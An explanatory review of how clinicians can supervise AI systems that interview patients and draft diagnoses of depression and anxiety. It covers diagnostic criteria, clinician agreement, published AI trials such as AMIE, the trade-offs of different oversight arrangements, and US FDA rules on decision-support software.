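# Clinician oversight of AI-assisted diagnosis of depression and anxiety

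## How depression and anxiety are diagnosed, and where AI enters

Depressive and anxiety disorders are among the most common mental disorders. About 280 million people, or 3.8% of the world's population, had depression in 2019, and anxiety disorders affect a similar share, according to *Psychometric Validation of the German International Depression Questionnaire*. A clinician diagnoses these disorders by talking to the patient and comparing the patient's account with written criteria. No laboratory test can diagnose major depression, according to the clinical reference site eMedicine. AI systems now do parts of this work. Most run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate new text. They collect symptoms before an appointment, conduct interviews and draft diagnoses, while a licensed clinician remains accountable for the result. The value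 of that clinician's oversight depends on how clinicians make these diagnoses themselves and how much they agree with one another.

### What the two diagnoses require

Most US clinicians use the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, now in its fifth edition (DSM-5). The table below follows two 2016 summaries from SAMHSA, the US government's agency for mental health and substance use: *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Major Depressive Episode/Disorder Comparison* and *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Generalized Anxiety Disorder Comparison*.

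| | Major depressive disorder | Generalised anxiety disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Depressed mood, or loss of interest or pleasure in almost all activities | Excessive worry about a number of things, which the person finds hard to control |
| Symptom count | Five of nine, at least one of them from the row above. The other seven: change in weight or appetite, disturbed sleep, visible agitation or slowing, fatigue, worthlessness or excessive guilt, poor concentration, thoughts of death or suicide | Three of six: restlessness, fatigue, poor concentration, irritability, muscle tension, disturbed sleep |
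| Duration | Most of the day, day after day, for at least two weeks | More days than not, for at least six months |
| Effect | Clinically significant distress or impairment | The same |
| Exclusions | A substance or medical illness (such as an underactive thyroid) as the cause; any past manic or hypomanic episode; a psychotic disorder that explains the episode better | A substance or medical illness (such as an overactive thyroid) as the cause; another mental disorder that explains the worry better |

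The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, likewise requires low mood or loss of interest for at least two weeks.

Ms Keller, an invented patient, is 34. For about seven months she has felt low most of the day, lost interest in her friends, slept badly, tired easily and struggled to concentrate at work. Those are five of the nine symptoms, enough for a major depressive episode. Over the same months she has worried on most days about her job and her rent, and she cannot stop. Generalised anxiety disorder requires three of six symptoms, including poor sleep, tiredness and poor concentration, so these three complaints count towards both diagnoses. DSM-IV ruled out generalised anxiety disorder if the worry occurred only during a mood disorder. DSM-5 dropped that rule and leaves the clinician to judge whether another disorder explains the worry better. One clinician might reasonably record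 both disorders and another only depression.

Ms Keller does not mention a week when she was 27. She was in high spirits, slept four hours a night without tiring, talked faster than her friends could follow and started three projects at once. She remembers it as a good week and sees no reason to mention it to a doctor she is seeing about feeling low. It may have been a hypomanic episode, a milder form of mania. MDedge's *evolution manic and hypomanic symptoms* gives the DSM-IV threshold as at least three symptoms over at least four days. *Bipolar disorders in DSM-5* adds that DSM-5 also requires persistently increased activity or energy alongside the change of mood. UpToDate's *DSM 5 TR criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) states that such episodes do not rule out major depressive disorder if a drug or a medical condition caused all of them. Ms Keller had taken no drugs and was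 well. If an interviewer establishes all this, her diagnosis becomes bipolar II disorder, which doctors treat differently.

DSM-5 defines a depressive episode the same way for major depressive disorder and bipolar II disorder, so only a patient's history, not her current symptoms, can show which one she has. Laboratory tests help rule out some other conditions, and the clinical overview *major depressive disorder* lists a thyroid test and a drug screen. But someone has to ask about past hypomanic episodes, because no laboratory test can detect them.

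### Questionnaires and interviews

The quickest instruments are self-report questionnaires. On the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire), the patient rates nine depressive symptoms over the past two weeks from 0 to 3, giving a total from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 does the same for seven anxiety symptoms, with a total from 0 to 21. Each takes a few minutes. Both measure severity and should be used to identify people who need a full diagnostic interview, not to make a diagnosis on their own. Suppose Ms Keller scores 16 on the PHQ-9 and 14 on the GAD-7. Both scores may be accurate, but neither questionnaire covers past spells of high energy, which can be a sign of bipolar disorder.

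In a structured diagnostic interview, the interviewer goes through the diagnostic criteria in a set order. The two best known are the SCID (Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5) and the MINI (Mini-International Neuropsychiatric Interview). *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) classes the MINI as structured and the SCID as semi-structured, because the SCID leaves more room for the clinician's own questions. The clinician version of the SCID takes 45 to 90 minutes, according to *Psychometric properties of Structured Clinical Interview for DSM‐5 Disorders‐Clinician Version (SCID‐5‐CV)*. The MINI's designers aimed for about 15 minutes. Both include questions about mania and hypomania, so an interviewer who follows either one will find out about Ms Keller's good week if she recognises it in the question.

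Most routine care relies on an ordinary clinical interview, in which the clinician decides what to ask and in what order. The clinician can follow up on an odd remark but can also forget a whole topic. A first psychiatric appointment often lasts about an hour, a visit to a family doctor much less. Vail, Cicconet and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADAPTS* that even scales that only rate severity are rare in everyday practice, mainly for lack of time.

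### How often two clinicians agree

Kappa measures how often two clinicians give a patient the same diagnosis, after correcting for the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

The American Psychiatric Association measured how well clinicians agree on a diagnosis while preparing DSM-5. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* describes the design. The trials involved 279 clinicians with ordinary training and 2,246 patients, more than 86% of whom came for two interviews, each with a different, randomly assigned clinician. The clinicians interviewed patients in their usual manner, without knowing any earlier diagnosis, then completed a computer checklist of the criteria. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports the results.

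Kappa for major depressive disorder was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35) when pooled over four adult sites, and ranged from 0.13 in San Antonio to 0.42 at UCLA. For generalised anxiety disorder, it was 0.20 (interval 0.02 to 0.36) at the University of Pennsylvania, the only adult site with a usable figure. The investigators classed values from 0.20 to 0.39 as "questionable". Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.56 for bipolar I disorder. The trials produced no firm figure for bipolar II, the disorder Ms Keller may have. Kappa at one site was 0.40, but the interval ran from 0.09 to 0.64.

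If two clinicians each diagnose major depressive disorder in a third of a clinic's patients, which is close to the rate at two of the four sites, they would agree on 56% of patients by chance and on 68% with a kappa of 0.28. The second clinician would confirm only about half of the first one's depression diagnoses. By the same arithmetic, if each diagnosed generalised anxiety disorder in 20% of patients, the rate at the Pennsylvania site, the second would confirm a little over a third of the first one's diagnoses.

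Much of the trouble comes from comorbidity, the presence of several disorders in one patient. *Part II* gives the example of a clinician who diagnoses depression, generalised anxiety, alcohol use disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, while a colleague decides that post-traumatic stress disorder alone explains all the symptoms, so they agree on one diagnosis and disagree on three. The investigators also point to the wide differences among patients who meet the criteria for major depressive disorder or generalised anxiety disorder.

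Careful clinicians can achieve higher reliability than the DSM-5 field trials found. Psychiatric News' *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials* stresses that the DSM-IV trials used screened patients and specially trained clinicians, whereas the DSM-5 trials took patients as they came. Structured questioning also seems to help. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, 60 people completed the same computer-assisted interview twice, and kappa was 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalised anxiety disorder. However, those were lifetime diagnoses, and repeating an interview also repeats its omissions. An interview with no question about past high energy would produce a diagnosis of major depressive disorder for Ms Keller every time, with excellent reliability. This matters for AI because software can easily put the same questions to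 everyone.

Doctors still disagree on some diagnoses even when they have the same facts. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, gave written cases to 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries. Any two doctors chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, and years of experience made no significant difference. The doctors matched the reference diagnosis, which senior psychiatrists had reviewed, in 88% of answers on the depression case, 73% on the anxiety case and 94% on the bipolar case. One written case per disorder is weak evidence of how doctors diagnose in clinics, but the bipolar figure suggests that they rarely miss bipolar disorder when they have the relevant history. For a patient like Ms Keller, getting that history is harder than recognising the disorder from it.

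A single clinician's opinion is therefore a limited test of an AI's accuracy. The reference standard is the judgement against which a diagnosis counts as right or wrong. If that standard is one clinician's ordinary interview, a faultless AI would be marked wrong whenever the clinician erred, and an AI that had learned the clinician's habits would score well while repeating the clinician's mistakes. A structured interview by a trained clinician is a better standard, and so are two independent clinicians with a rule for settling disagreements. *Part II* acknowledges that a single assessment may be insufficient for diagnoses with kappas in this range.

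The same weakness affects supervision. A clinician's decision to approve or overrule the AI's draft does not show whether the draft was right, especially when the clinician and the AI worked from the same incomplete interview. The clinician is still needed because, unlike a second reader of the transcript, they can go back to the patient and ask more questions.

### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

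Studies of diagnostic tools mainly report three measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disorder whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disorder whom the test does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disorder, which is what a clinician wants to know when the test flags a patient.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disorder is among the people tested, so a value measured in a psychiatric clinic does not apply to a family practice. If 100 of 1,000 patients in a family practice are depressed, a test with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity flags 85 of them and 135 of the 900 who are not, so only 39% of the flags are correct. In a psychiatric clinic where 400 of 1,000 patients are depressed, the same test flags 340 patients correctly and 90 wrongly, so 79% of the flags are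 correct.

Errors in the reference standard affect all three measures, which also depend on what the test is meant to detect. Ms Keller is a true positive for a tool meant to detect a current depressive episode, but if her good week was hypomania, she is a false positive for a tool meant to detect major depressive disorder, even though she gave both tools identical answers.

### Where AI enters

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health* (2026), a primary care guide from Massachusetts General Hospital, lists triage, remote diagnosis and monitoring, and treatment planning among the clinical uses of generative AI. In diagnosis, AI can help with intake, the interview and symptom scoring, draft the diagnosis, and give a second opinion.

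Computer-based intake predates current AI systems. In the DSM-5 trials, patients completed a symptom review on a laptop or tablet in the waiting room, and the clinician could read a summary before the interview. A language model can also ask follow-up questions and write the summary in prose. But a hurried clinician might ask about little beyond what the summary lists, which in Ms Keller's case would be low mood, worry and poor sleep.

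When the AI conducts the interview, it also determines which topics come up. Mohammadi and colleagues built PsyCIDRA, a system in which one program interviews the patient without a fixed questionnaire and another reads only the finished transcript. If the first program never asks about past periods of high energy, the second has no information about them.

Scoring symptoms is a narrower task than diagnosis, and even a perfect severity score would not settle Ms Keller's diagnosis. Vail and colleagues, who work for Deliberate Solutions, the company behind ADAPTS, use separate software agents to score individual symptoms from recorded interviews. The agents use the Hamilton scales, two long-established rating scales for depression and anxiety. On the depression interviews where the ratings diverged most, the software's total error against a senior expert's ratings was 22 points, compared with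 26 for the original human raters. The gap is small, and the benchmark came from a single expert.

A draft diagnosis goes further by proposing a disorder. PsyCIDRA's second program ranks up to three hypotheses for an expert to review, lists the supporting, conflicting and missing evidence for each, and marks findings as present, denied, unclear or unassessed. For Ms Keller, seeing hypomania marked "unassessed" would be more useful to the supervising clinician than a confident top-ranked diagnosis. One limit of the test on human volunteers is that two psychologists judged which diagnoses the transcript supported, so failing to ask a question did not lower the AI's score on that measure. They rated the quality of the interviews separately.

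An AI used for a second opinion judges the same material as the clinician. The Massachusetts General guide cites a study in which ChatGPT-4's evaluations matched physicians' on 966 of 1,176 lists of possible diagnoses drawn from published case reports. Agreement was 82%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63, and the guide calls the study exploratory. Case reports also already include the patient's history. If an interviewer never asked about Ms Keller's good week, a second reader with only the transcript, whether human or AI, could notice the missing question but could not supply her answer.

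## Choosing a supervisory arrangement

A supervising clinician can correct only the mistakes that show up in the material they read or in conversation with the patient. A clinic therefore has to decide what the clinician will see, and when the clinician will make a judgement, before it introduces an AI interviewer. The table compares five arrangements, which clinics can combine.

| Arrangement | What the clinician sees | When the clinician judges | Errors the clinician can catch | Errors the clinician will probably miss |
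|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-prepared assessment: the AI collects information, then the clinician interviews the patient and makes the diagnosis | A summary or transcript, then the patient | At the appointment, before there is a diagnosis | Missing questions, misunderstood answers, a mismatch between the patient's words and manner | Topics that the summary omits and a hurried clinician never raises |
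| Asynchronous sign-off: the AI interviews the patient and drafts a diagnosis, which a clinician reviews before the patient receives it | Transcript, notes and draft diagnosis | Hours or days after the interview | Statements that the transcript does not support, poor reasoning, obvious gaps | The patient's manner, answers to questions nobody asked, sincere but wrong answers |
| Live monitoring: a person watches the AI's conversation as it happens and can stop it | The conversation, sometimes the patient too | During the conversation | Danger, distress, harmful advice | Gradual diagnostic errors that break no stopping rule, rare events when attention lapses |
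| Second reading: clinician and AI judge the same material separately, and a stated rule settles disagreements | The same material as the AI, without the AI's conclusion | Before seeing the AI's answer | Reasoning errors that only one of them makes | Gaps in the shared material, errors that both make |
| Sampling audit: clinicians check a chosen share of cases after the AI's output has been used | Selected transcripts and outputs | After the patient has received the result | Faults that recur across many patients | Errors in every case outside the sample |

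An AI-prepared assessment is the only arrangement in which the clinician always speaks to the patient before making the diagnosis. Limbic Access, a chatbot that collects symptoms for talking-therapy services in England, supplies information for this kind of assessment.

In asynchronous sign-off, the clinician usually works from text, which does not show affect, the emotion a person expresses through their face, voice and movements. If Ms Keller typed that she was coping, the clinician would not know whether she was crying. The clinician also cannot ask a question that the AI left out. Expert ratings of PsyCIRA, the AI interviewer that Mohammadi and colleagues tested, suggest that such omissions will be common. The experts gave it an average of 4.68 out of 5 for the clarity of its questions but only 3.04 for ruling out medical and biological causes. The comparison interviewer scored 4.55 and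 3.57. The two reviewers even disagreed about which interviewer asked better diagnostic questions, so a clinician reading a transcript may not notice that a question is missing.

Video would provide some of the information that text leaves out. Google has built a video version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), its experimental AI for medical consultations. One component keeps a running list of signs it sees and hears, such as affect and the pace of speech. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, tested it on 100 acted scenarios in five clinical domains, one of which combined neurology and psychiatry. Physician evaluators rated it as good as or better than primary care physicians at taking a history and making a diagnosis, but its developers say it is still weak at handling subtle shades of emotion. That weakness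 is serious in depression, and it also affects a reviewer who relies on the AI's notes on a patient's mood. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, tested a related Google system on 20 acted consultations. They conclude that text-only work misses the real difficulties of a consultation, and they favour having AI support a doctor and patient who are both present.

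Second reading is familiar from radiology, where two people read the same scan. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychologist Robert Levenson imagines an AI giving a similar second opinion on psychological tests and recorded observations. The clinician has to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, because automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or the evidence) would otherwise make the two readings less independent. If the clinician's diagnosis always stands, the AI's reading makes a difference only when a disagreement leads the clinician to review the case, and preferably to see the patient again.

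The largest published sampling audit is of AI coaching rather than diagnosis. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, offers an AI coach for use between sessions and instructs it not to give diagnostic impressions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik et al., 2026) describes how the coach was supervised over 352,649 conversations. While one language model talks to the client, a second checks each message for signs of danger. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays crisis contacts and notifies the client's therapist. Another model later scores every conversation. Clinicians then read a selection that favours conversations with safety events, low scores or unusual length, along with a random sample of unflagged ones.

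The clinicians found two recurring faults. The safety system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services, and the coach tended to take the client's side in disputes with other people. Nobody could have recognised either pattern from a single transcript. The lead author works for Grow Therapy, so this is a company's account of its own product.

An audit does much less for an individual patient. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 diagnoses, 20 of them wrong, and clinicians audit a random 5%. They read 50 cases and find one error on average, which leaves the other 19 patients with a wrong diagnosis.

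### Guardrailed AMIE: sign-off tested with actors

Google's guardrailed AMIE is the most thorough test of asynchronous sign-off so far. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built a version of AMIE that interviews patients by text but must not give them individualised medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis or a tailored recommendation about tests, treatment or lifestyle. A physician has to approve any such advice before the patient receives it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work.

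The system has three AI components, called agents, and a screen for the physician.

- The dialogue agent takes the history. It updates a summary of the patient before each reply. Once it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions that could distinguish between them. At the end it reads back its summary, invites corrections and tells the patient that a physician will review the conversation.
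- The guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If it detects medical advice, it rewrites the reply, with up to three attempts per turn.
- The note agent writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what someone has measured or observed), assessment (the likely diagnoses and the reasons for them) and plan (the next steps). It then drafts a message to the patient.
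- The clinician cockpit shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit everything except the transcript, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers compared the system with two groups of clinicians in a randomised study of 60 acted scenarios. One group was 20 early-career primary care physicians. The other was 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, who are trained to diagnose and treat patients, often under a physician's supervision. Each actor played the same scenario three times, once with the AI and once with a member of each group. Like the AI, the clinicians worked by text and had to withhold advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing who had conducted the interview, and another 19 physicians rated the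 results.

| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individualised medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-ranked diagnosis matches the scripted one (top-1 accuracy) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approves the message to the patient, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Reviewer's edits fail to improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80% |

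The abstention figures depend on what counts as advice, and a single evaluator rated each consultation. Three medical students who had earlier labelled 1,309 turns of AMIE dialogue agreed on only 80% of them. The AI also had an advantage over the physicians, who normally tell patients what they think and had no training in withholding it. An AI rater produced the accuracy figures by comparing each diagnosis with the script, although human evaluators also preferred AMIE's diagnoses.

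Reviewing a case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation, but the consultation times came from the original AMIE study, which involved other physicians and was not part of the randomised comparison. Physicians took slightly longer to review AMIE's cases than the clinicians' cases, probably because AMIE's notes were longer. In interviews afterwards, the reviewing physicians described editing as mentally demanding.

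The figures on edits raise the most doubt about relying on sign-off. The reviewing physicians improved the diagnostic quality of AMIE's work in only 4 of 60 scenarios, left it unchanged in 43, and lowered it in 13 (21.7%). Independent evaluators also judged that the reviewers had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

Some of this may be due to the study's design. AMIE's drafts already scored high, so changes were more likely to lower their scores than to raise them, an effect known as regression to the mean. The reviewers had no specific training for the task, and they could not contact the patient or order tests themselves. Their edits also corrected details that the AI had invented or misremembered and improved the recommendations for follow-up, benefits that a diagnostic score does not measure. In one case, AMIE had overlooked the patient's pain in the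 upper right abdomen and so considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely. Anyone who compares the note with the transcript can see errors like that.

None of the 60 scenarios appears to have been psychiatric. Vedadi and colleagues took the scenarios' conditions from the original AMIE study, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), which excluded psychiatry.

### The AMIE clinic study: live monitoring with real patients

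Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston then tried AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment in primary care. This version of AMIE did tell patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as topics to discuss at the appointment.

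The study combined live monitoring with AI-prepared assessment. A physician watched each conversation through a shared screen, with their camera and microphone off. They had instructions to stop the conversation if the patient asked, or if they saw an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, significant distress caused by the AI, or potential for clinical harm. Immediately afterward, the same physician spoke to the patient to correct any errors. A different clinician then saw the patient at the appointment, with AMIE's transcript and summary available beforehand.

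The physicians stopped none of the 100 conversations, but they stepped in with remarks three times. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE after it described a past operation as upcoming. With a sample of this size, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. Triage staff had already removed emergencies, and the patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have affected how they behaved.

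AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases analysed, and its first choice was right in 56%. The final diagnosis came from a review of each patient's records eight weeks later. AMIE's confidence in its answer was unrelated to whether the answer was right. A clinic therefore has little reason to use an AI's confidence to choose which cases a human checks.

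Getting the transcript to clinicians was harder than supervising the chat. In 16 of the 60 returned surveys, clinicians reported having no chance to review AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. The tool was separate from the clinic's records system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it.

Continuous monitoring occupies a physician for the whole conversation, but other services have tried less demanding versions. Vedadi and colleagues describe two examples. With Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, a general practitioner must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. The trial of Therabot, a mental health chatbot, combined automatic checks with human monitors who could bring in a clinician within minutes.

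### What carries over to depression and anxiety

The design of guardrailed AMIE is well suited to diagnosing depression and anxiety. A clinic can use one program to interview patients about mood and worry and another to block premature diagnoses, and give the reviewer the full transcript alongside the note. A psychiatric service could also use the four stopping criteria and the conversation with a physician afterwards, but it would need to add criteria for suicide risk, psychosis and mania.

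The accuracy figures do not apply to a patient like Ms Keller. Each scenario had a known answer, and the actors' scripts contained the relevant facts, whereas she does not know that her good week matters. Guardrailed AMIE also did worst on the objective section of the note, which it often left empty, and both groups of clinicians did better on it. Psychiatry can least do without this section, because it records what the clinician observes about the patient's appearance, speech, movement and affect.

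The time saved may also differ. A reviewer may need to telephone the patient to find out whether they were ever hypomanic, or whether worry began before low mood, and the cockpit study did not include such calls in its timings.

The clinic study provides no evidence that AMIE is safe for patients with depression or anxiety. Brodeur and colleagues excluded mental health complaints because earlier simulated studies had not validated AMIE for them. Even so, one patient had to leave the study during the chat because they wanted to discuss a mental health problem rather than the complaint on the booking. Such patients will reach any general medical chatbot, whatever its exclusion rules. The supervising physicians also worried that AMIE might validate health anxiety too readily, which would reinforce the very symptom being investigated in an assessment for an anxiety disorder.

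The failure to get transcripts to clinicians is also relevant to assessments of depression and anxiety, because it had nothing to do with the patients' complaints. If the clinician has not read what the AI prepared, the appointment is the same as an ordinary one, except that the patient has chatted with the AI beforehand.

### How much should the clinician do?

Psychiatrists and researchers disagree about how much of this work a clinician should keep. In *AI as a Task-Replacing Tool for Psychiatric Care* (2026), Christoph Correll, a psychiatrist at Zucker Hillside Hospital in New York, proposes that an AI avatar ask patients at home about earlier hospital stays, medication and other history. Patients would correct the summary before the clinician receives it, and inconsistent answers would signal that the clinician needs to conduct a full interview. He would also let software suggest diagnoses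 and treatments during or after the visit, with the clinician free to reject them. Correll is chief medical officer of MedLink Global, a company that develops such software.

*AI and the Future of Psychiatry* (Correll, 2026), a longer record of the same conversation, reports that, as a safeguard, the company's system must ask for missing information, such as whether the patient has ever been manic, instead of making a recommendation. But Correll also suggests that clinicians can skip areas such as trauma or substance use when the patient has reported no problem there. That saves time if the patient's "no" is reliable. Ms Keller would honestly say that she had never been manic, and a clinician who skipped the subject because of that answer would reach the wrong diagnosis.

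Ruan, Hu and ShangGuan (2026), in *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare*, take a similar position but present no trial data of their own. In their example of a patient with depression, AI condenses records, laboratory results and questionnaires into a brief, so the clinician can spend the whole session exploring the patient's experience. They warn that checking the AI's work could itself become a burden. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman goes further, arguing in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection that a human must always be involved because nobody has shown that AI can assess its own workings without bias.

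Vedadi and colleagues base their case for sign-off on ordinary medical practice, in which physicians already take responsibility for patients whom nurse practitioners and physician assistants have interviewed. If physicians can do the same for an AI, patients can be interviewed at any hour without a clinician watching. Their results show that the procedure is workable with actors. The comparison is weaker in psychiatry, because a nurse practitioner who has met the patient can report that the patient seemed agitated or avoided a question, and a physician reviewing an AI's text interview has nobody to give such a report. Some of the physicians who used the cockpit also said they would always want to verify certain warning signs themselves.

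Other researchers doubt that routine human checking adds much. Scult and colleagues cite research on vigilance in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching for rare events for more than 30 minutes. As an AI improves, its errors become rarer and a reviewer becomes more likely to miss them. Scult and colleagues conclude that clinicians should concentrate on flagged cases and on the quality of the system as a whole. The law professor Hank Greely, also writing for the American Academy, would not require a human if those who promote AI can show that patients do at least as well without one. The physicians' edits in the guardrailed AMIE study give these doubts some support, although the physicians were using unfamiliar software and had no patient to call.

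Two contributors to the same collection take positions between these and would vary the supervision required. The psychiatrist Daniel Barron would set it by task, with light supervision for booking appointments and substantial supervision for definitive diagnoses. Nicholas Jacobson, who worked on the Therabot trial, would set it by the strength of the evidence. He thinks no generative AI is ready, on present evidence, to be used without supervision in mental health care.

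Much of the dispute depends on where the AI's errors arise. If the AI asks the right questions but draws the wrong conclusion, a clinician can correct the diagnosis by reading the transcript, so sign-off is a sensible safeguard. If it reasons well from an incomplete interview, editing the draft will not supply the missing information. The second problem is probably more serious for depression and anxiety, because these diagnoses depend so heavily on history. Clinicians also agree so poorly on them that a reviewer who changes the AI's diagnosis will often be replacing one defensible opinion with another. The critics therefore have a good argument against having clinicians rewrite drafts, but a much weaker one against having them question patients.

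### A rule for choosing

None of these studies compared the five arrangements in patients with depression or anxiety. The following rule is based mainly on what a clinician can find out under each arrangement, and it applies only where the law permits that arrangement.

1. Urgency comes first. If a patient may be in danger, or shows signs of psychosis or mania, a clinician should speak to them at once, whatever stage the AI has reached. A service that opens an AI interview to new patients should monitor it live until testing has shown that its automatic alerts work, and a clinician must be available to answer those alerts.
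2. Severity and novelty come next. A first diagnosis calls for an AI-prepared assessment, and so do severe symptoms, marked impairment or a treatment that has failed. In all of these cases a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment, and the clinician has to establish the history in person or by video.
3. The setting determines whether sign-off is acceptable. It suits a narrow question about a patient whom the service already knows, such as whether symptoms have returned after a clinician established the diagnosis and asked about past mania. The reviewer must have the transcript and an easy way to contact the patient. A family practice, where a larger share of positive results will be false, should be slower to use sign-off than a specialist clinic, and should refer doubtful cases to a psychiatrist.
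4. Staffing determines how long the clinician's interview lasts, but should not remove it. A service with too few clinicians can replace the full appointment with a short call about past high energy, medical causes, alcohol and drugs, danger, and anything in the transcript that does not fit. Live monitoring saves no clinician time when a clinician does the watching, so it belongs mainly in a service's early months.

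Second reading is a useful addition for difficult cases, provided that someone can go back to the patient when the two readings differ. Every service also needs a sampling audit that includes some randomly chosen cases, because reviewers who see only flagged cases cannot find the problems that were never flagged.

Suppose Ms Keller, a new patient at a family practice, answers "not at all" to the PHQ-9's question about thoughts of death or self-harm, and nothing else suggests immediate danger. Since this would be her first diagnosis, the rule points to an AI-prepared assessment. She completes the AI interview at home, describes seven months of low mood and worry, and says she has never had a manic episode.

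A reviewer signing off on Ms Keller's diagnosis would find five depressive symptoms in a coherent transcript and could reasonably approve major depressive disorder. A second reader would probably agree. A live monitor would have had no reason to stop the conversation, and an audit would be unlikely to select her case. At an appointment, the clinician can rephrase the question and ask whether she has ever needed far less sleep than usual and still felt full of energy, which leads her to remember the week when she was 27.

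If the practice has no appointment for six weeks, a clinician should telephone her within days and ask the same question before anyone prescribes an antidepressant. If she had reported thoughts of suicide, the clinician would have to call the same day. Once a clinician has diagnosed her and her treatment is stable, the AI could do her routine symptom checks, with a clinician signing off each result.

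## What the law requires of the supervising clinician

Medical device law mainly binds the company that makes a diagnostic AI. The supervising clinician answers to a licensing board and, if a patient sues, to a court. Some US states have also passed laws on AI in mental health care. Device law still matters to the clinician, because decision-support software can be exempt from it in the United States only if a clinician can check the basis of the software's recommendations.

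### When diagnostic software is a medical device in the United States

US federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that helps clinicians make decisions if it meets all four conditions in the table. The table's explanations follow *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding, but it shows how the agency intends to apply the statute.

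| Condition | How the FDA reads it | An AI for diagnosing depression and anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment | Scans, heart tracings and continuous glucose readings all rule out the exemption | Typed answers are acceptable; analysis of the voice probably is not |
| It works with medical information | Symptoms, demographic details, single test results, clinical guidelines | PHQ-9 answers and a written history qualify |
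| It supports a healthcare professional with recommendations | Lists of options, ranked or unranked, that do not replace or direct the professional's judgement | A ranked list of possible disorders qualifies; a definitive diagnosis does not |
| It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation | The professional must not have to rely primarily on the software, and the decision must not be urgent | The clinician needs to see the evidence, the gaps and the results of clinical studies |

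The FDA counts psychologists, clinical social workers and nurses as healthcare professionals, so the exemption does not require a physician to be in charge. A single product can have both exempt and regulated functions. The entry on voice analysis is based on an example in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the same document. In that example, software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a patient coughing or reciting sentences is a device. Software that infers depression from a patient's tone of voice would presumably be one too.

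Independent review is the hardest condition for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that the maker identify the intended users and patients, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how it works, what data the developers relied on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and anything missing or unexpected. In Ms Keller's case, it would show that nobody had established whether she had ever been hypomanic. Machine-learning software can qualify for the exemption, but the FDA wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to each patient.

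In one of the guidance's examples, a program ranks depression treatments for a clinician by comparing the patient's record with a database of clinical studies. Although its users, patients and inputs are clear and the decision is not urgent, the FDA classes the program as a device because the clinician cannot read the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient. A language model that gives fluent reasons for a diagnosis but no account of its data or testing would have similar trouble avoiding that classification.

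Software can meet the FDA's condition by enabling a clinician to review its recommendations, even if nobody at the clinic does so. This could happen in a clinic like the one in the AMIE study, where some clinicians had no chance to read the AI's material before the appointment.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a clinician a single, specific output instead of a list of options, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that proposes a single diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values because the alternatives are highly improbable. The clinician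 then reviews and finalises the diagnosis.

That concession probably would not cover an AI that drafted only "major depressive disorder" for Ms Keller, because generalised anxiety disorder and bipolar II disorder both remain plausible until someone asks her more questions. A ranked list of possible diagnoses would be safer legally and more useful to the clinician.

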